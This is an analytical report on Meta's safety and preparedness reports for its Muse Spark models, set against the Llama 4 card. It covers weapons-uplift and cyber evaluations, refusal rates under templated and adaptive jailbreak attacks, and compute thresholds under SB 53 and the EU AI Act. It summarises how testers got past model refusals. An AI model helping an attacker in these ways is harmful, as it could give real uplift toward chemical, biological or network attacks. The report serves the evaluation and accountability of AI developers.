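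Muse Spark was at least possibly enabling on 10 of the 15 tasks, versus 8 for the best open-weight model in the comparison. Meta tested a version without safety training and still had to get around its remaining refusals. The model had no tools, so Meta regards the results as a lower bound.

These results have three weaknesses. Several of the synthesis tasks shared a format, so the model's successes on them are not fully independent. The open-weight model that came second also graded all the answers, including its own. Experts disagreed about how high a score would show that a model could really help an attacker. Meta acknowledges the shared format and the disagreement, and it states that the open-weight model graded the answers.

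Meta concluded that it could not rule out Muse Spark contributing substantially to a chemical or biological threat scenario. It rated the model high risk before safeguards and moderate or lower after them. In the Llama 4 card, Meta had described testing for the same kind of contribution but reported no result or risk level.

Most of the published evidence for the lower rating is about refusals. In the framework's example of an acceptable result on BioTIER, a set of biosecurity prompts, a model refuses or safely answers at least 80% of direct requests and 40% of requests under standard attacks. The Meta AI assistant refused 98.0% of direct requests and at least 92.6% under each of five attacks.

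But these attacks used fixed templates, and a real attacker can adapt. In a separate test on general forbidden requests, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time and against GPT-5.4 37.6% of the time. Meta says it plans to look into adaptive attacks for chemical and biological requests.

### A cyber finding

Muse Spark solved 79.0% of Cybench challenges within ten attempts, which is above the level at which the framework calls for harder tests. Irregular, the outside testing firm, gave it 20 attempts at each of ten scenarios that required carrying out a whole attack across several machines. The model completed none. It scouted networks competently and sometimes got into the first machine, but consistently failed to move on to others. Meta rated the model's cyber risk as moderate or lower.

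The Muse Spark report gives the number of scenarios and attempts, who ran them, how the model failed and the resulting risk level. Meta left this kind of link between result and threshold out of the Llama 4 card.

The extra detail also lets a reader dispute the rating. Irregular also tested Muse Spark on 27 single-step challenges, and it solved 19 at least once in 20 attempts. Meta writes that reliable success on individual phases "may represent meaningful uplift to adversaries" who can do the rest themselves. A model that helps with one difficult phase could be a material factor in an attack without completing it alone. Meta's rating may well be right, since one success in 20 attempts isn't reliable. But its example of a high-risk result for network attacks requires much more automation than its definition of high risk does.

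### What the Muse reports withhold

Meta does not publish the weapons tasks or the full list of safeguards, because either could help an attacker. It identifies the open-weight comparison models only as A, B and C, and omits the figures for its tests of ordinary content safety. It postponed a full assessment of new biological weapons, the third chemical and biological outcome, until a future deployment requires one. Its listed chemical and biological tests include no uplift study with people, so the ratings depend on the model's answers and on experts' judgement of how useful those answers would be.

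The report's timing could also be better. It is dated 28 April, 20 days after Muse Spark's launch. The framework calls for publication "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which doesn't clearly require a report on the day of release.

On 3 June 2026, Meta published a second, narrower report, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, about a version of the model that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents. This version scored 60.9% on the human pathogens test, up from 55.7%, and 51.9% on the virology test, up from 49.7%. Meta kept the same risk ratings, with chemical and biological risk rated high before safeguards and moderate or lower after them.

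Meta didn't repeat the full set of hacking exercises, because users could reach the model only through a chat window without hacking tools. Instead, it compared repeated attempts by ordinary Muse Spark with a set-up similar to Contemplating on some of the hardest challenges, at budgets from $10 to $500. The repeated attempts succeeded more often at every budget, but Meta doesn't give the success rates. On a test of fraud skills, Contemplating refused every request, so Meta had no ability score to report.

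### Hosted models and open weights

Meta excluded malicious fine-tuning from both reports because users had no access to the weights. This was reasonable for a hosted model, but neither report would have been enough for Llama 4, which has open weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers should specify which attackers they are considering before they test. The attacker for a chat service might be someone who writes clever prompts, but developers releasing open weights also have to consider someone who can retrain the model and keep a copy indefinitely.

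The same model can therefore need different evidence when Meta changes how it is released. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which Meta published in July 2026, again rates the risk as high before mitigations and moderate or lower after them. In August, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), Meta promised to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks. The framework gives a move from closed to open release as an example of a change that calls for an updated preparedness report. For an open release, Meta would have to show that the risk stays moderate even after users remove the filters and retrain the model.

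Meta made the promise when it released the weights of Muse Glimmer. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls the model Meta's first open-weights release since Llama 4, although Code World Model came out in between. The model card that Unsloth reproduces has a preparedness entry covering chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and rates the chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Meta could easily have included a similar line in the Llama 4 card.

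In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) presented two models as the company's most capable to date. They should count as frontier models under Meta's definition, so the new reporting duty called for a preparedness report on each release. It is unclear whether Meta published one. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers safeguards for agents rather than evidence about weapons.

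The people who set the standard may also change. In August, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company's board was adopting a structure that would let it define AI safety criteria, according to SiliconANGLE.

### Llama 4 since its release

Meta has tested Maverick again, but only as a comparison for newer models. It has not published a risk level for Llama 4 with any of these scores. The new framework doesn't require it to, since Meta says only that it "may choose to reevaluate certain models" under the revised rules. Meta's duty to update preparedness reports doesn't apply to Llama 4, which never had one.

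It is unclear whether Meta has amended the card's safety section. The copies hosted by NVIDIA and Microsoft lack the cyber conclusion that Stanford CRFM quotes. Meta may have added or removed that conclusion, or NVIDIA and Microsoft may have left it out. None of the copies contains a chemical or biological conclusion.

Meta still offered both models for download on its Llama 4 product page in August 2026. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* lists twelve partners that host or distribute Llama models, adds that there are many others, and confirms that Meta can't see what users do with downloaded copies.

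### Training compute and disclosure laws

California and the European Union both use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, to decide which models face their strictest rules. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter per token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Both Llama 4 models have 17 billion active parameters:

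- **Scout:** 6 × (17 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) ≈ 4.1 × 10^24 operations
- **Maverick:** 6 × (17 × 10^9) × (22 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

| Legal threshold | Scout | Maverick | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: more than 10^26 operations | 4% of the threshold | 2% | From 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk: more than 10^25 operations | 41% | 22% | From 2 August 2025, or by 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |

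The estimate is rough because it leaves out later fine-tuning, the part of the model that processes images, and some of the extra work for long inputs. Chip time provides a check. Meta used 7.38 million hours on H100 chips, which can do about 10^15 operations a second at the usual precision. At full speed throughout, the chips would have done about 2.7 × 10^25 operations for both models. The estimates above total about a quarter of this, which is plausible because chips rarely run at full speed.

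Behemoth creates a larger uncertainty, because Maverick was trained partly on its outputs. If Behemoth processed all 22 trillion of Maverick's training tokens, this would have taken 2 × (288 × 10^9) × (22 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 operations. That alone is above the EU threshold, though well below California's. The true figure may be lower, and how much of Behemoth's computation counts towards Maverick's total is a legal question.

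SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Llama 4 appears to be too small for this requirement to apply, and Meta released it almost nine months before the law took effect. The law also imposes company-wide duties on the developers it covers, but these don't require a retroactive report on Llama 4.

The legal position in the EU is less clear, because lawyers could argue over whether Meta has placed Llama 4 on the market there. Meta's licence gives European companies no rights to the multimodal models, but Meta says that companies based elsewhere may sell products containing them in the EU. If Meta has placed Llama 4 on the EU market, the AI Act as adopted in 2024 gives it until August 2027 to comply with the rules for general-purpose models, which cover technical documentation, copyright and a public summary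 of the training data.

The Act requires developers to evaluate and reduce severe risks only if their models pose systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. Even then, the Act would not require Meta to publish its original weapons test results for Llama 4, because most of the required documentation goes to regulators.
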